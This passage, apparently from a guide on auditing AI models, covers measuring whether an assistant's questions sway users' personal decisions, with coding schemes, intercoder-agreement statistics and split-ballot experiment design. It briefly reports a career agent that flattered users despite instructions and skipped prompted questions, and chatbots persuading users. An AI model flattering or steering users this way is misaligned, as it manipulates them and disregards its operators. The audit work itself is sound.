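| User | Rejects the premise | She denies something the question assumes | "It wouldn't cost me anything" |
| User | Adopts the assistant's words | She describes her situation with a loaded word or phrase that the assistant introduced | "I suppose fear is what's keeping me there" |
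| User | Gives a minimal reply | She answers in a few words without reasons | "Not sure" |
| User | Changes position | She states a different leaning from the one she stated before | From "I'll probably stay" to "maybe it's time to go" |

The unit for coding is an exchange, made up of the assistant's question, the user's reply, the assistant's next message and the user's reply to that. Suppose a user writes that she'll probably stay in her job but wants to think it over. The assistant asks wording A, which the coder marks as presupposing a cost. She replies that she is bored but would lose her pension if she left. The assistant asks only how the boredom affects her, so the coder marks a one-sided follow-up. She answers that it's costing her a lot and maybe she should go, and the coder adds one code for adopting the word "cost" and another for changing position.

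Ongena and Dijkstra warn that a code should never depend on what happens later. A coder who already knows that the user decided to resign may be quicker to call the assistant's question leading, and this bias would make leading questions appear to precede resignations. The coder should therefore judge the question before seeing the reply. For "changes position", a second coder can work from the user's messages alone, and so won't know which wording the user received. Coders also shouldn't know what result the auditor expects.

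The 15 percent threshold works well for "asks what is meant", which is always a sign of trouble, but less well for the other user codes. Many users will write "cost" simply because it is the obvious word to answer with, and a user may change position because the question helped her. "Rejects the premise" is also ambiguous, since a one-sided question that many users push back on may do less harm than one whose slant nobody notices. For these codes, the auditor learns more by comparing a wording's rate with the rate for its mirror image.

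A frequent fault may also make no difference to users, which is a reason not to rank an assistant's faults by how often coders find them. Nepal and colleagues coded nine kinds of conversational move in every turn of their career-planning agent. The agent praised participants in half of its turns, although it was instructed not to flatter them. This praise was not linked to any outcome, unlike the agent's repeated requests that participants make a decision.

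### Consent and privacy

Survey interviewers ask permission to record, and Fowler says that almost everyone who agrees to an interview also agrees to be recorded. Hess and Singer dropped 11 of their 147 recordings because the permission was not on the tape. Users of an assistant never agreed to an interview, and those who accepted an app's terms of service may not expect a stranger to read their conversations about private matters, such as a plan to resign.

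The consent request should say that people will read the chat and whether a model run by another company will process it. It should cover the whole conversation, since a coder needs the earlier messages to judge whether a question presupposes something. Users also write about managers and partners who haven't consented, so the auditor has to remove their names too. Once the coding is done and checked, the auditor can keep the codes and delete the text. The report can paraphrase examples, because a user's boss might recognize a quotation.

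### Measuring agreement between coders

The auditor should have two people separately code some of the same exchanges, because if they mark different things, the rates in the report depend on who did the coding. Ongena and Dijkstra recommend choosing random parts of many interviews rather than a few complete interviews, because interviews differ more from each other than parts of one interview do.

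In this invented example, two coders read the same 200 exchanges and flag those in which the user rejects the premise. Each coder flags 20, with 10 in common.

| | Coder 2 flags it | Coder 2 doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Coder 1 doesn't | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, so the observed agreement $p_a$ is 0.90. Most of that comes from the 170 exchanges in which neither saw anything. Two common statistics try to remove the agreement that would occur by chance, $p_e$, and both have the form

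$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

They differ in how they estimate chance. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of exchanges that the two coders flag, and $p$ the average of the two. All three are 0.1 here. For *Cohen's kappa*,

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2) = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44$$

For *Gwet's AC1*,

$$p_e = 2p(1-p) = 0.18, \qquad AC_1 = \frac{0.90-0.18}{1-0.18} \approx 0.88$$

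Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two coders who each flagged one exchange in ten at random would agree on 82 percent of exchanges, mostly ones neither had flagged. The actual coders exceeded that by 8 points out of a possible 18.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objects that coders don't guess on every case, and counts agreement as due to chance only where at least one coder guessed. Gwet estimates how often that happens as $4p(1-p)$, which is 0.36 here, and assumes that the coders then agree half the time, which gives a chance agreement of 0.18. As a behavior becomes rarer, this estimate approaches 0 while kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1. Kappa and Gwet's statistic, AC1, are equal when each coder flags half of the exchanges. If each coder had flagged 100 and both had flagged the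 same 90, agreement would still be 90 percent, and both statistics would be 0.80.

Most behaviors worth coding are rare. In the interviews that Johnson and colleagues analyzed, each behavior occurred in 3.5 to 7 percent of exchanges. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models coded 62,096 answers. They agreed on 97 percent of the answers, but kappa was 0.60 because the behavior occurred in only about 5 percent.

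Gwet and others call it a paradox that high agreement can come with a low kappa. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, but a close relative of kappa comes out at −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. One rater put five people in the rare category, the other put two, and nobody was on both lists. An auditor looking for the rare cases would be right to find that worrying.

If coder 2 in the example had flagged no exchanges, agreement would still be 90 percent and kappa would fall to 0, but AC1 would rise slightly, to 0.89. The auditor should therefore report both statistics along with the counts. The most informative result in the example may be that both coders flagged only 10 of the 30 exchanges that at least one of them flagged.

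Kappa and AC1 also need separate scales. Hess and Singer follow a scale on which a kappa above 0.75 is excellent and one from 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 on a scale meant for kappa. If both were read on the same scale, the 200 judgments in the example would be fair by one statistic and excellent by the other.

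Agreement varies from code to code, so an average across all codes can hide one with low agreement. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, kappa ranged from 0.47 for "has a problem answering" to 0.83 for "requests clarification". If agreement on a code is low, the auditor can rewrite its description with examples, merge it with a similar code or drop it.

### Using a language model as coder

A language model can code every exchange in a large log, but the auditor needs people to check that its codes are right. The first step is to build a reference set by having two people code a random sample of exchanges without seeing each other's codes or the model's. With only one person, the model could look good or mediocre depending on who was hired. In *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), the model's kappa was 0.74 with one human coder and 0.44 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other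 was 0.53.

A random sample may contain hardly any cases of a rare behavior. The auditor can add exchanges that probably contain it, but should report agreement on them separately. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* used a balanced set of 80 replies for this purpose and cautions that kappas from that set can't be compared with those from the natural mix of replies.

The auditor next chooses a model and a prompt. For each coding task, *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers real users' sessions with coding agents, tested 9 to 11 models and 2 to 4 versions of the prompt against 100 human-coded items. Testing many combinations is sensible, but the best score will partly reflect luck on those particular items. The auditor should choose the combination on one half of the reference set and measure agreement on the other half.

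The model has to pass on each code separately, as Nepal and colleagues required of theirs. A reasonable rule is that it should agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but a model can meet this rule and still code poorly. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a model that coded how assistants respond when users disagree with them. The hardest code had four options for what happened to the assistant's original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the model and a person, and 0.54 between two people. But on the answers where the two people agreed, the model matched them only 45 percent of the time. This rose to 85 percent when the researchers reduced the options to whether the assistant had kept or dropped its claim. An auditor coding "changes position" should likewise start with yes or no and use a rating scale for the size of the change.

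Asking a model which codes are reliable can't replace this check. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), models were poor at predicting which of 17 codes human coders would agree on. A simple text search can help check some codes. In the same study, the results of a search for empathetic phrases correlated at 0.71 with the coded rate of empathy. For "adopts the assistant's words", a program can list the words in a user's reply that first appeared in the assistant's question, and a person can review cases where the program's result differs from the model's code.

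When the model codes the full log, a second model from another company can code it too, and people can review the exchanges the two code differently. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that these exchanges are often the hard ones. Experts agreed with each other on 93 percent of texts where models agreed, compared with 60 percent where models disagreed. People should also read a random sample of the exchanges on which the models agree, because two models can make the same mistake.

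The auditor should keep the coding prompt and model version fixed for the whole audit. If the coding model changes, the new one has to pass the same check, and the auditor should then use it to recode the old transcripts. Otherwise a rise in one-sided follow-ups between March and June might come from the change of coder. The auditor should also repeat the check with newly coded examples when the assistant's version changes, since the new version may ask kinds of questions that the reference set doesn't contain.

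### What coding misses

Behavior coding can miss misunderstandings because coders can only mark what people show. Cannell and colleagues used follow-up probes to check how respondents had understood some of the survey questions, and found 12 that at least 15 percent of people had misunderstood. Requests for clarification had reached 15 percent for only five of those. One question was about how many days illness had kept people in bed for more than half of the day. Some took half a day in bed to mean two to four hours and others twelve or more, but few saw any need to ask.

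A user who reads wording A as advice to resign may list three sensible drawbacks of staying and thank the assistant. None of the user codes then applies, unless she writes the word "cost". If she decides that evening, the log won't contain that either.

When a user changes position in the log, the codes don't show that the question caused it. Some people change their answers anyway, as the video group did in the policy experiment. The assistant also chooses its question based on what the user has written, so people who got wording A might have decided to resign whatever it asked. To test whether the question caused the change, the auditor has to assign the questions to users at random.

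## Designing a split-ballot experiment with real users

A split-ballot experiment can show whether a question's wording shifts users' conclusions, which the transcripts can't, because it randomly assigns each user to wording A or wording B, regardless of what she has written to the assistant.

A split-ballot experiment is needed because close study of two wordings doesn't reliably show whether people will answer them differently. *More on the value of split ballots* (Fowler, 2004) compares six pairs of survey questions, most with only about 75 people per version. In one pair, 71 percent of people said they had ever had at least 12 drinks in any one year. Only 53 percent said yes to the nearly identical question of whether they had ever averaged more than one drink a month in any one year. People reported 4.7 days of strenuous tasks at home in the past month when the question gave examples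 such as chopping wood, and 2.7 days when it didn't. Examples of types of dentist made no visible difference to how recently people said they had seen one. Fowler doubts that even a skilled question designer could have predicted which examples would matter.

### Four arms

Researchers call each randomly assigned group an *arm*. The job example needs four:

| Arm | What the assistant asks |
|---|---|
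| Wording A | "What would staying another year cost you?" |
| Wording B | "What would leaving now cost you?" |
| Balanced | "What would you lose by staying another year, and what would you lose by leaving now?" |
| Prompt to think | "Take a minute to think your decision over." |

After the chat, every user goes to a separate page and rates how likely she is to leave her job, from 0 to 100. The main result is the difference between the average ratings in arms A and B. The other two arms help show which of the two wordings produced the difference.

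A fifth arm with no question, to measure the effect of asking anything at all, would take a quarter more people.

The balanced question has to mention one side first, so half of the users in that arm should read the part about leaving first. The full question is also safer than a shorter version such as "What would staying or leaving cost you?", because a user who replies in her own words may write only about the side she notices. *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues, 2005) reports a test of a similar shortcut in two national telephone surveys. Interviewers asked either whether the US government "is or is not doing enough" to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism, or a version that spelled out both views. The answers were almost the same, with 67.4 and 66.5 percent saying "enough"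 in the first survey. But these respondents only had to choose between two answers, so the result may not hold for open replies.

### Assigning users at random

A program should randomly assign each user to an arm just before the assistant asks its question. If everyone who came on Monday got A and everyone who came on Tuesday got B, the comparison would also reflect any differences between the two days. Assigning users this late keeps people who leave earlier out of the experiment, so they can't unbalance the arms. A user who opens a second chat should stay in the same arm.

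Chance can still put more people who want to leave in one arm than in another. If the auditor knows which way each user leans, the program can prevent this by assigning arms in shuffled blocks. For example, each block of eight users who lean toward leaving would have two in each arm.

Shaeffer and colleagues checked their random assignment in the first survey by comparing the two halves on ten characteristics, including age, income, party and an answer to an earlier question, and found no significant differences. This check can catch a programming mistake, but a single significant difference is no cause for alarm. Ten independent checks at the usual 5 percent level have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one significant difference even if the program works perfectly.

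Dropout is more worrying when it happens after users have been randomly assigned a wording. Suppose 15 percent of users close the app when they see wording A, and 5 percent when they see B. Those who quit may be the ones who found the question most upsetting, and the remaining users in the two arms are no longer comparable. The auditor should report how many people left each arm, and can email the rating question to those who left to recover some of the missing answers.

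### Fixed wording or instruction

A developer can insert wording A into the assistant's reply word for word, so that everyone in the arm gets the same question. The model generates the replies after the user answers, and the measured shift includes their effect. If the next question is only about the boredom, its influence is part of the effect of wording A, as it would be in ordinary use. An auditor who wants to isolate the first question can end the chat after the user's reply.

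The alternative is to instruct the model, for example with "Ask the user what another year in the job would cost." The model may then rephrase the question, put a sentence of sympathy before it, or skip it, much as the career-planning agent hardly ever asked the challenging questions in its prompt. The auditor can count how many users in each arm got the intended question by using the transcript code for departures from the instructed wording, and should also count how many later got the other arm's question.

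The auditor should analyze every user in the arm to which the program assigned them, whatever the assistant went on to ask. Researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis. Dropping the users who never got the question undoes the random assignment. Suppose wording A has no effect, and each arm has 400 users, of whom 300 are calm and end up at 50 on the scale, while 100 are distressed and end up at 80. The average in every arm is 57.5. Now suppose the model skips wording A with distressed users. If the auditor keeps only the 300 who got it, their average is 50, and the question appears to have moved people 7.5 points toward staying.

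The result is then the effect of giving the model the instruction, which is smaller than the effect of the question if the model often skips the question. The auditor can correct for this by dividing the shift by the share of users who got the question. If 80 percent of an arm got wording A, nobody in the comparison arm did, and the whole arm shifted by 4 points, the shift among those who got the question was 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. This assumes that the instruction affected users only through the question, which would be false if it also made the assistant's tone gloomier.

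### How many users

The number of users needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings within an arm and $\delta$ is the smallest gap the auditor wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size $\delta$. This chance is called the *power* of the experiment. The two numbers add up to 2.8. As Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains, a true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero for 80 percent power. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from the chance of who ended up in which arm.

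If $\sigma$ is 25 and the auditor wants to detect a gap of 3 points, then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 625}{9} \approx 1{,}090$$

per arm, or about 4,360 people for all four.

If the users also gave a rating before the chat, the auditor needs fewer of them. Most of the variation in the final ratings comes from some people having wanted to leave all along. Adjusting for the earlier rating removes the variation it predicts, which reduces the required sample from $n$ to $n(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two ratings. If $\rho$ is 0.8, then 1,090 falls to about 390.

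| Smallest gap to detect | Users per arm, rating afterwards only | Users per arm, adjusting for an earlier rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 390 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 880 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 3,530 |

A correlation of 0.8 is a realistic assumption and would reduce the standard error by 40 percent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) found a median reduction of 41 percent in experiments that gave different groups different information.

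Participants may be hard to find, since they need to have a real decision to make. The research organization NORC surveys 1,000 American adults twice a month and, in *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions*, promises results of a wording experiment in 7 to 10 business days. If 5 percent of those adults were seriously thinking of resigning, one survey would supply 50 participants. At that rate, an outside auditor would have to screen about 31,000 people to fill four arms of 390, and about 87,000 to fill four arms of 1,090. A developer can instead invite users who have just mentioned resigning. The developer has to tell them that they are taking part in a test, but doesn't have to say what it is about.

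### Whether asking beforehand changes the result

An earlier rating is easy to collect, but users may stick to the number they gave, which would hide a shift. They may also take the second request as an invitation to change their answer, which would exaggerate the shift.

Evidence is mixed on whether asking people the outcome question before the treatment, as well as after it, changes the measured effect. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no sign of a change in six experiments, and many researchers adopted the practice. Jordan and colleagues then ran six well-known political experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 Americans in total, and randomly varied whether people answered beforehand. Effects were on average 20 percent smaller when they did. The number of other questions in between mattered very little, but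 the surveys were short, so the results don't show what a gap of days or weeks would do.

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found the opposite. They asked people whether Washington, D.C. should become a state, showed them an argument, and immediately asked again. An argument about corrupt local officials lowered support by 9.2 points when they asked the same people twice, but by only 2.2 points when they asked separate groups once. In a second experiment, on drug prices, an argument lowered support by 51 points with the repeated question and by 23 without it. Their design measured how far people moved from their own first answers, while the job experiment compares arms that have all answered twice. Still, the auditor can't assume that an earlier rating always shrinks the effect.

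The *Solomon four-group design*, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, tests this directly. The auditor randomly picks half of each arm to give a rating beforehand, while the other half answers only afterwards. With two wordings, this makes four groups. Here are invented averages after the chat, with 545 users in each group:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also rated beforehand | 56 | 52 | 4 |
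| Rated only afterwards | 57 | 52 | 5 |

The gap is 1 point smaller among those who had already given a rating. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 points smaller to 2.5 points larger, so the earlier rating could have shrunk the gap a great deal or enlarged it. (A *95 percent confidence interval* is calculated so that, over many repeated experiments, 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true value.) Detecting a true difference of 1 point would take more than 26,000 users per arm, so the Solomon design can reveal only large distortions.

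If there is no sign of a distortion, the auditor can combine the two halves. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Solomon* recommends Stouffer's method, which merges the p-values from the two halves. For an audit, it is more informative to average the two gaps, giving more weight to the more precise one. In the example, the half with earlier ratings gets about three quarters of the weight, and the combined gap is 4.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.8. The report should still give the two gaps separately, since only the gap from the half without earlier ratings is certain to be free of their effect.

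When the auditor can't run the full design, the choice depends on the claim. To detect a shift, it is better to ask users for a rating before the chat, even if that shrinks the shift by a fifth. A true gap of 3 points would then appear as 2.4, and detecting it would take about 610 users per arm, still well under 1,090. Showing that there is no shift worth worrying about takes more care, because shrinking the gap makes a biased question look better. One remedy is to shrink the equivalence margin from 3 points to 2.4. Another is to ask for the earlier rating in a separate survey some days before the chat, in the hope that users will forget their number. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design*, a guide for field experimenters, also recommends collecting such measures some time in advance.

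Jordan and colleagues would still leave out the earlier question when the topic is especially sensitive. Resigning is probably less sensitive than leaving a partner, so an audit that covers both may need a different design for each.

### Reading the result

Suppose the average is 57 after wording A and 52 after wording B, with 400 users per arm who gave a rating only afterwards. The standard error of the gap is

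$$25\sqrt{\frac{2}{400}} \approx 1.77$$

and the 95 percent interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 1.77, or about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Zero is outside it, so the choice of wording shifted users' conclusions. The size of the shift remains uncertain. It could be half the 3-point margin or nearly three times as large.

Now suppose the gap is 0.5 points with 1,090 users per arm. The standard error is 1.07, so the interval includes zero. The auditor can't conclude that the wording makes no difference just by testing whether the gap differs from zero, because the result could also be non-significant if a large gap existed and the experiment was too small to detect it.

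When Fowler tested a question about dentist visits, 60 percent of people given the version with examples had seen a dentist in the past six months, compared with 57 percent of those given the version without. Fowler concluded that the examples had essentially no effect. With fewer than 80 people per version, though, the 95 percent interval for that gap runs from about −12 to 18 points. That range includes gaps as large as the one between the two drinking questions, which Fowler rightly treats as a serious problem. Shaeffer and colleagues had about 480 people per version, enough to rule out gaps of more than about 6 points between their two balanced forms.

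Economists often make this mistake too. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reanalyzed the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in 81 articles from top journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates were too imprecise or too large to pass a lenient test of whether the effect was negligible.

Such a test is called an *equivalence test*. The usual version, which Lakens explains in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, consists of two one-sided tests. For a margin of 3 points, the first checks whether the data rule out a gap of 3 or more, and the second whether they rule out a gap of −3 or less. The wording pair passes only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90 percent interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error at its own end. If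 the true gap were exactly 3, the top of the interval would fall below 3 only 5 percent of the time.

In the example, the 90 percent interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.07, or about −1.3 to 2.3, so it passes. The auditor can rule out a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. Claiming that the wording has no effect would be too strong, since a gap of 1 point is still quite possible.

Combining both tests gives four possible outcomes:

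| Gap | Users per arm | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion for a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 1.5 to 8.5 | 2.1 to 7.9 | A shift, possibly a negligible one |
| 0.5 | 1,090 | −1.6 to 2.6 | −1.3 to 2.3 | No shift as large as the margin |
| 2 | 400 | −1.5 to 5.5 | −0.9 to 4.9 | Inconclusive |
| 1.2 | 5,000 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 | A shift, but a negligible one |

The third row is the result people most often misreport as "no effect", and only more data can resolve it. Even 1,090 users per arm may not be enough to pass the test. An experiment of that size would pass about 75 percent of the time if the true gap were zero, and only 57 percent of the time if it were 1 point. An auditor who hopes to clear a wording should plan for more users than the formula for detecting a shift suggests, about 1,190 per arm for an 80 percent chance of passing when the true gap is zero.

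All of this depends on the margin. Lakens advises setting it in the units of the scale and always stating it next to the conclusion, because passing with a margin of 10 points means little. One way to choose it is to measure how far people's ratings move when they say their view has changed. This may not work for opinions, because in experiments by Jordan and colleagues, half of the people whose answers had changed said their views had stayed about the same. An average also doesn't show how individuals changed, since a 3-point gap could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that 3 users in 100 went from certain they would stay to certain they would leave.

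### Testing an instruction on many topics

An experiment on the job question measures an instruction's effect only on that question. An auditor testing an instruction, such as "Ask one open question that helps the user weigh the decision," usually wants to know its effect across all the decisions people bring to the assistant. The same instruction might move people toward resigning, have no effect on people choosing a school, and discourage people from moving in with a partner.

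Suppose the instruction's effect varies between topics with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 4 points. If the auditor tests it on $J$ randomly chosen topics, with $n$ users in each arm altogether, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Recruiting more users shrinks only the second term. The first term alone leaves an error of 4/√4 = 2 points with four topics and 4/√25 = 0.8 points with 25.

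| Topics | Users per arm, all topics together | Error from topics | Error from users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,090 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 10,900 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 1,090 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 10,900 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Testing 25 topics with 1,090 users per arm estimates the average effect more precisely than testing four topics with ten times as many users per arm. Four topics are too few to estimate well how much the effect varies between topics, so the 90 percent interval would extend about 4.7 points on either side of the estimate. With an interval that wide, the auditor could never show that the average effect lies within ±3 points.

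The auditor lists the topics on which people ask the assistant for help and draws a random sample, because picking the topics that seem most interesting would favor those with large effects. The auditor then recruits people who face each decision and randomly gives half of them the assistant with the instruction and half the assistant without it. The ratings must run in the same direction on every topic, such as from 0 for keeping things as they are to 100 for making the change. Otherwise a push toward change would count as positive on one topic and negative on another.

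With 1,090 users per arm spread over 25 topics, each topic has only about 44 users per arm. The estimate for any one topic then has a standard error of over 5 points, so the topics will appear to differ much more than they do. A statistical model that pools the topics can separate real variation between them from the noise. Clifford and Rainey, in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, describe methods for analyzing experiments that run in parallel on many topics.

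The report should include the estimate of how much the effect varies across topics, because the average can be zero even when the instruction shifts people on many of them. If the effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4, the instruction shifts people by more than 3 points in either direction on about 45 percent of topics. Its average effect would still pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3, given enough topics. To find out which topics are affected, the auditor would then have to run a separate experiment on each suspect one, with its own full sample.

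### Subgroups

An auditor may also want to know whether wording A affects some users more than others. Detecting such a difference takes far more people than detecting the average effect. Gelman gives an example with two equal groups, where the treatment effect is 25 in one and 15 in the other. The average effect is 20, and the difference between the groups is 10, half as large. The difference has twice the standard error of the average, because each group contains only half the people and the difference combines the errors of two estimates. An effect half the size with twice the standard error needs 4² = 16 times the sample to achieve the same power.

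In the job example, the wordings might have a gap of 3.75 points among users under 40 and 2.25 among older users. An experiment with 1,090 users per arm can detect the average gap of 3 points, but detecting the difference between the age groups would take about 17,400 per arm. With 1,090, the auditor has a 10 percent chance of finding a significant difference between the groups. If the auditor does find one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only overestimates can reach significance at that sample size.

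The factor of 16 applies only if the difference is half the size of the average effect. If wording A moved only the younger users, the difference would be twice the average, and the original sample would be enough. The statistics blog Data Colada warns against keeping the same number of people per cell when a follow-up study tests whether an effect found in one group disappears in another. Even if the effect disappears completely, power falls from 80 percent in the first study to 51 percent in the second.

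The comparison between users who lean toward leaving and users who lean toward staying is worth planning for, while most other subgroup results are better treated as hints. In the invented example where wording A pushed everyone 15 points further in the direction they already leaned, the average effect was zero, but the effects on the two groups differed by 30 points. About 44 users per arm would be enough to detect that difference.

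The auditor has to define subgroups by something that was true before the assistant asked its question. The question's wording partly determines who writes a long reply, so comparing users who wrote long replies to wording A with users who wrote long replies to wording B compares different kinds of people. Jordan and colleagues had this problem when they split people by whether they had correctly noticed a change in their own answers. Treated people were wrong more often than the others (34 percent compared with 29 percent), so the split partly undid the random assignment, and the researchers considered the result only suggestive.

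### Several comparisons and preregistration

Four arms can be paired in six ways. If none of the wordings had any effect and the auditor tested all six pairs at the 5 percent level, there would be about a 20 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent by six corrects for this but raises the sample needed to detect a 3-point gap from 1,090 to about 1,680 per arm. The auditor can keep the smaller sample by naming one main comparison in advance, such as A against B, and testing only that one at the full 5 percent.

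Claims of equivalence, by contrast, need no correction for multiple comparisons. To claim that all six gaps are within ±3, the auditor needs every gap to pass the equivalence test, so extra comparisons make a false claim less likely. They also make a set of harmless wordings more likely to fail, because one pair failing by chance is enough.

The auditor should write these decisions down and deposit them in a public registry before seeing any data. Researchers call this *preregistration*. For the job experiment, the document would contain:

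- the exact text of each arm, the model version, and whether the wording is fixed or comes from an instruction
- who can take part, how many people, and when recruitment stops
- the main outcome, the main comparison and the equivalence margin
- the subgroups, and how to treat people who drop out

The stopping rule matters because results fluctuate as they come in. An auditor who tests for a gap at five evenly spaced points during recruitment, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm, compared with 5 percent for a single test.

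Researchers can change a preregistered plan if they report the change. Jordan and colleagues replaced their planned analysis of the distance between the two questions with a simpler one, and explained in a footnote that the original had shown no consistent pattern. They also reported that asking beforehand biased the results, contrary to their registered prediction.

### Asking again some weeks later

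For the delayed follow-up, the auditor can send everyone the same question two to four weeks later and ask what they have done since, such as applying for another job or handing in their notice.

If 70 percent of users reply, the auditor needs to start with about 1,560 per arm to end up with 1,090. The users who reply in one arm may also differ from those who reply in another, for instance if people who resigned after wording A are too busy to answer. As with earlier dropouts, the auditor should report the reply rate for each arm and keep all users in the arm the program drew for them.

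Actions are harder to compare than ratings because few people act within a month. If 13 percent of users who got wording A had resigned and 10 percent of those who got wording B had, the study would need about 1,770 replies per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller steps, such as updating a CV, are easier to study because more people take them, but they are less serious.

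The gap may also shrink as users talk to partners and colleagues, as the groups in the policy experiment ended up alike after discussion. Some users will have resigned before then, so the auditor should look at both how many people acted and when.

The follow-up also makes it harder to show users the other side of their decision, as the interviewer does at the end of a cognitive interview. If they see the balanced question right after the first rating, later ratings no longer measure the effect of the original wording. One compromise is to ask for the second rating after a few days, then show everyone the balanced question and treat anything measured later as a record of what people did. For decisions that are hard to reverse, the auditor may have to give up the follow-up and show the balanced question immediately.

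## What experiments with real users have found

The 3-point gap in the job experiment was invented, so an auditor planning a real test needs evidence of how far an assistant is likely to move people. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people to different wordings of an assistant's question and then asking what they had concluded about a matter of values, but nobody seems to have done this. The nearest studies either test questions on tasks with a correct answer or vary something larger, such as the framing of a whole conversation.

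### Asking instead of telling

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 210 people judge whether statements were logically valid. One group got an AI's recommendation and explanation, a second got an AI's explanation turned into a question, and a third got no help. The group that got questions was the best at spotting flawed statements.

This experiment compares asking with telling, but it doesn't compare different questions. Its task also has a correct answer, unlike a decision about a job.

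Among experiments on matters of value, the policy experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to testing whether reflection questions shift users' conclusions, because its chatbot asked such questions. But the chatbot asked several and responded to the answers, so the effect can't be traced to any one question.

Two other studies coded the questions that chatbots asked unprompted. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), people debated topics such as GPS trackers for children with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. When the chatbot asked about organizations or sources, such as what criteria a monitoring body should meet, the person's position changed in the next message 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent after a logical argument and 45 percent after a general question about the topic. Some questions therefore look more powerful than arguments, but the figures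 cover only the 73 people who had changed their opinion by the end. The chatbot also chose when to ask, so it may have asked about organizations mostly when people were already wavering.

In the voice experiment on feminism, Frantzi and colleagues coded whether the chatbot asked questions that presuppose a premise, as wording A ("What would staying another year cost you?") does. The chatbot arguing that feminism had gone too far asked more of these questions than the one arguing the opposite, yet it moved people much less. If leading questions had caused most of the shift, the chatbot that asked more of them would probably have moved people more. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the two chatbots also differed in other ways, such as how often they offered facts.

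### Changing the framing

Wording can matter even when an AI's position stays the same. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans rate factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI message about each, and rate it again. The messages varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Detailed messages with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident messages also moved ratings toward the AI's position but made fewer people switch sides, so recording only which side people ended up on would have missed part of their effect. A surprising number of ratings moved away from the AI's position, often because people had misread which side it was on.

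The messages were short texts written in advance, so the design isolates the effect of wording well. But each message supported one side or answered a factual question, which a reflection question doesn't do.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* reports an experiment on framing in conversation. 336 Americans rated on an eight-point scale whether the country should cut or raise defense spending, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and rated it again. One chatbot argued for a cut and another for an increase, both appealing to fiscal responsibility, while a third stayed neutral. The average rating fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for a cut, rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for an increase, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the 0.43-point difference for the "increase" chatbot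 was statistically significant, but the 0.19-point difference for the "cut" chatbot was not.

The design doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that framing alone can move people. The prompts for the two partisan chatbots told them to "persuasively convince the user", while the neutral prompt told the chatbot to avoid persuading, so the effect could come from the framing, the persuasion or both. There was also no group that skipped the chat, so we can't tell whether the neutral chatbot caused the fall of 0.25 points or whether it would have happened anyway. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey, which could have made the three groups less comparable.

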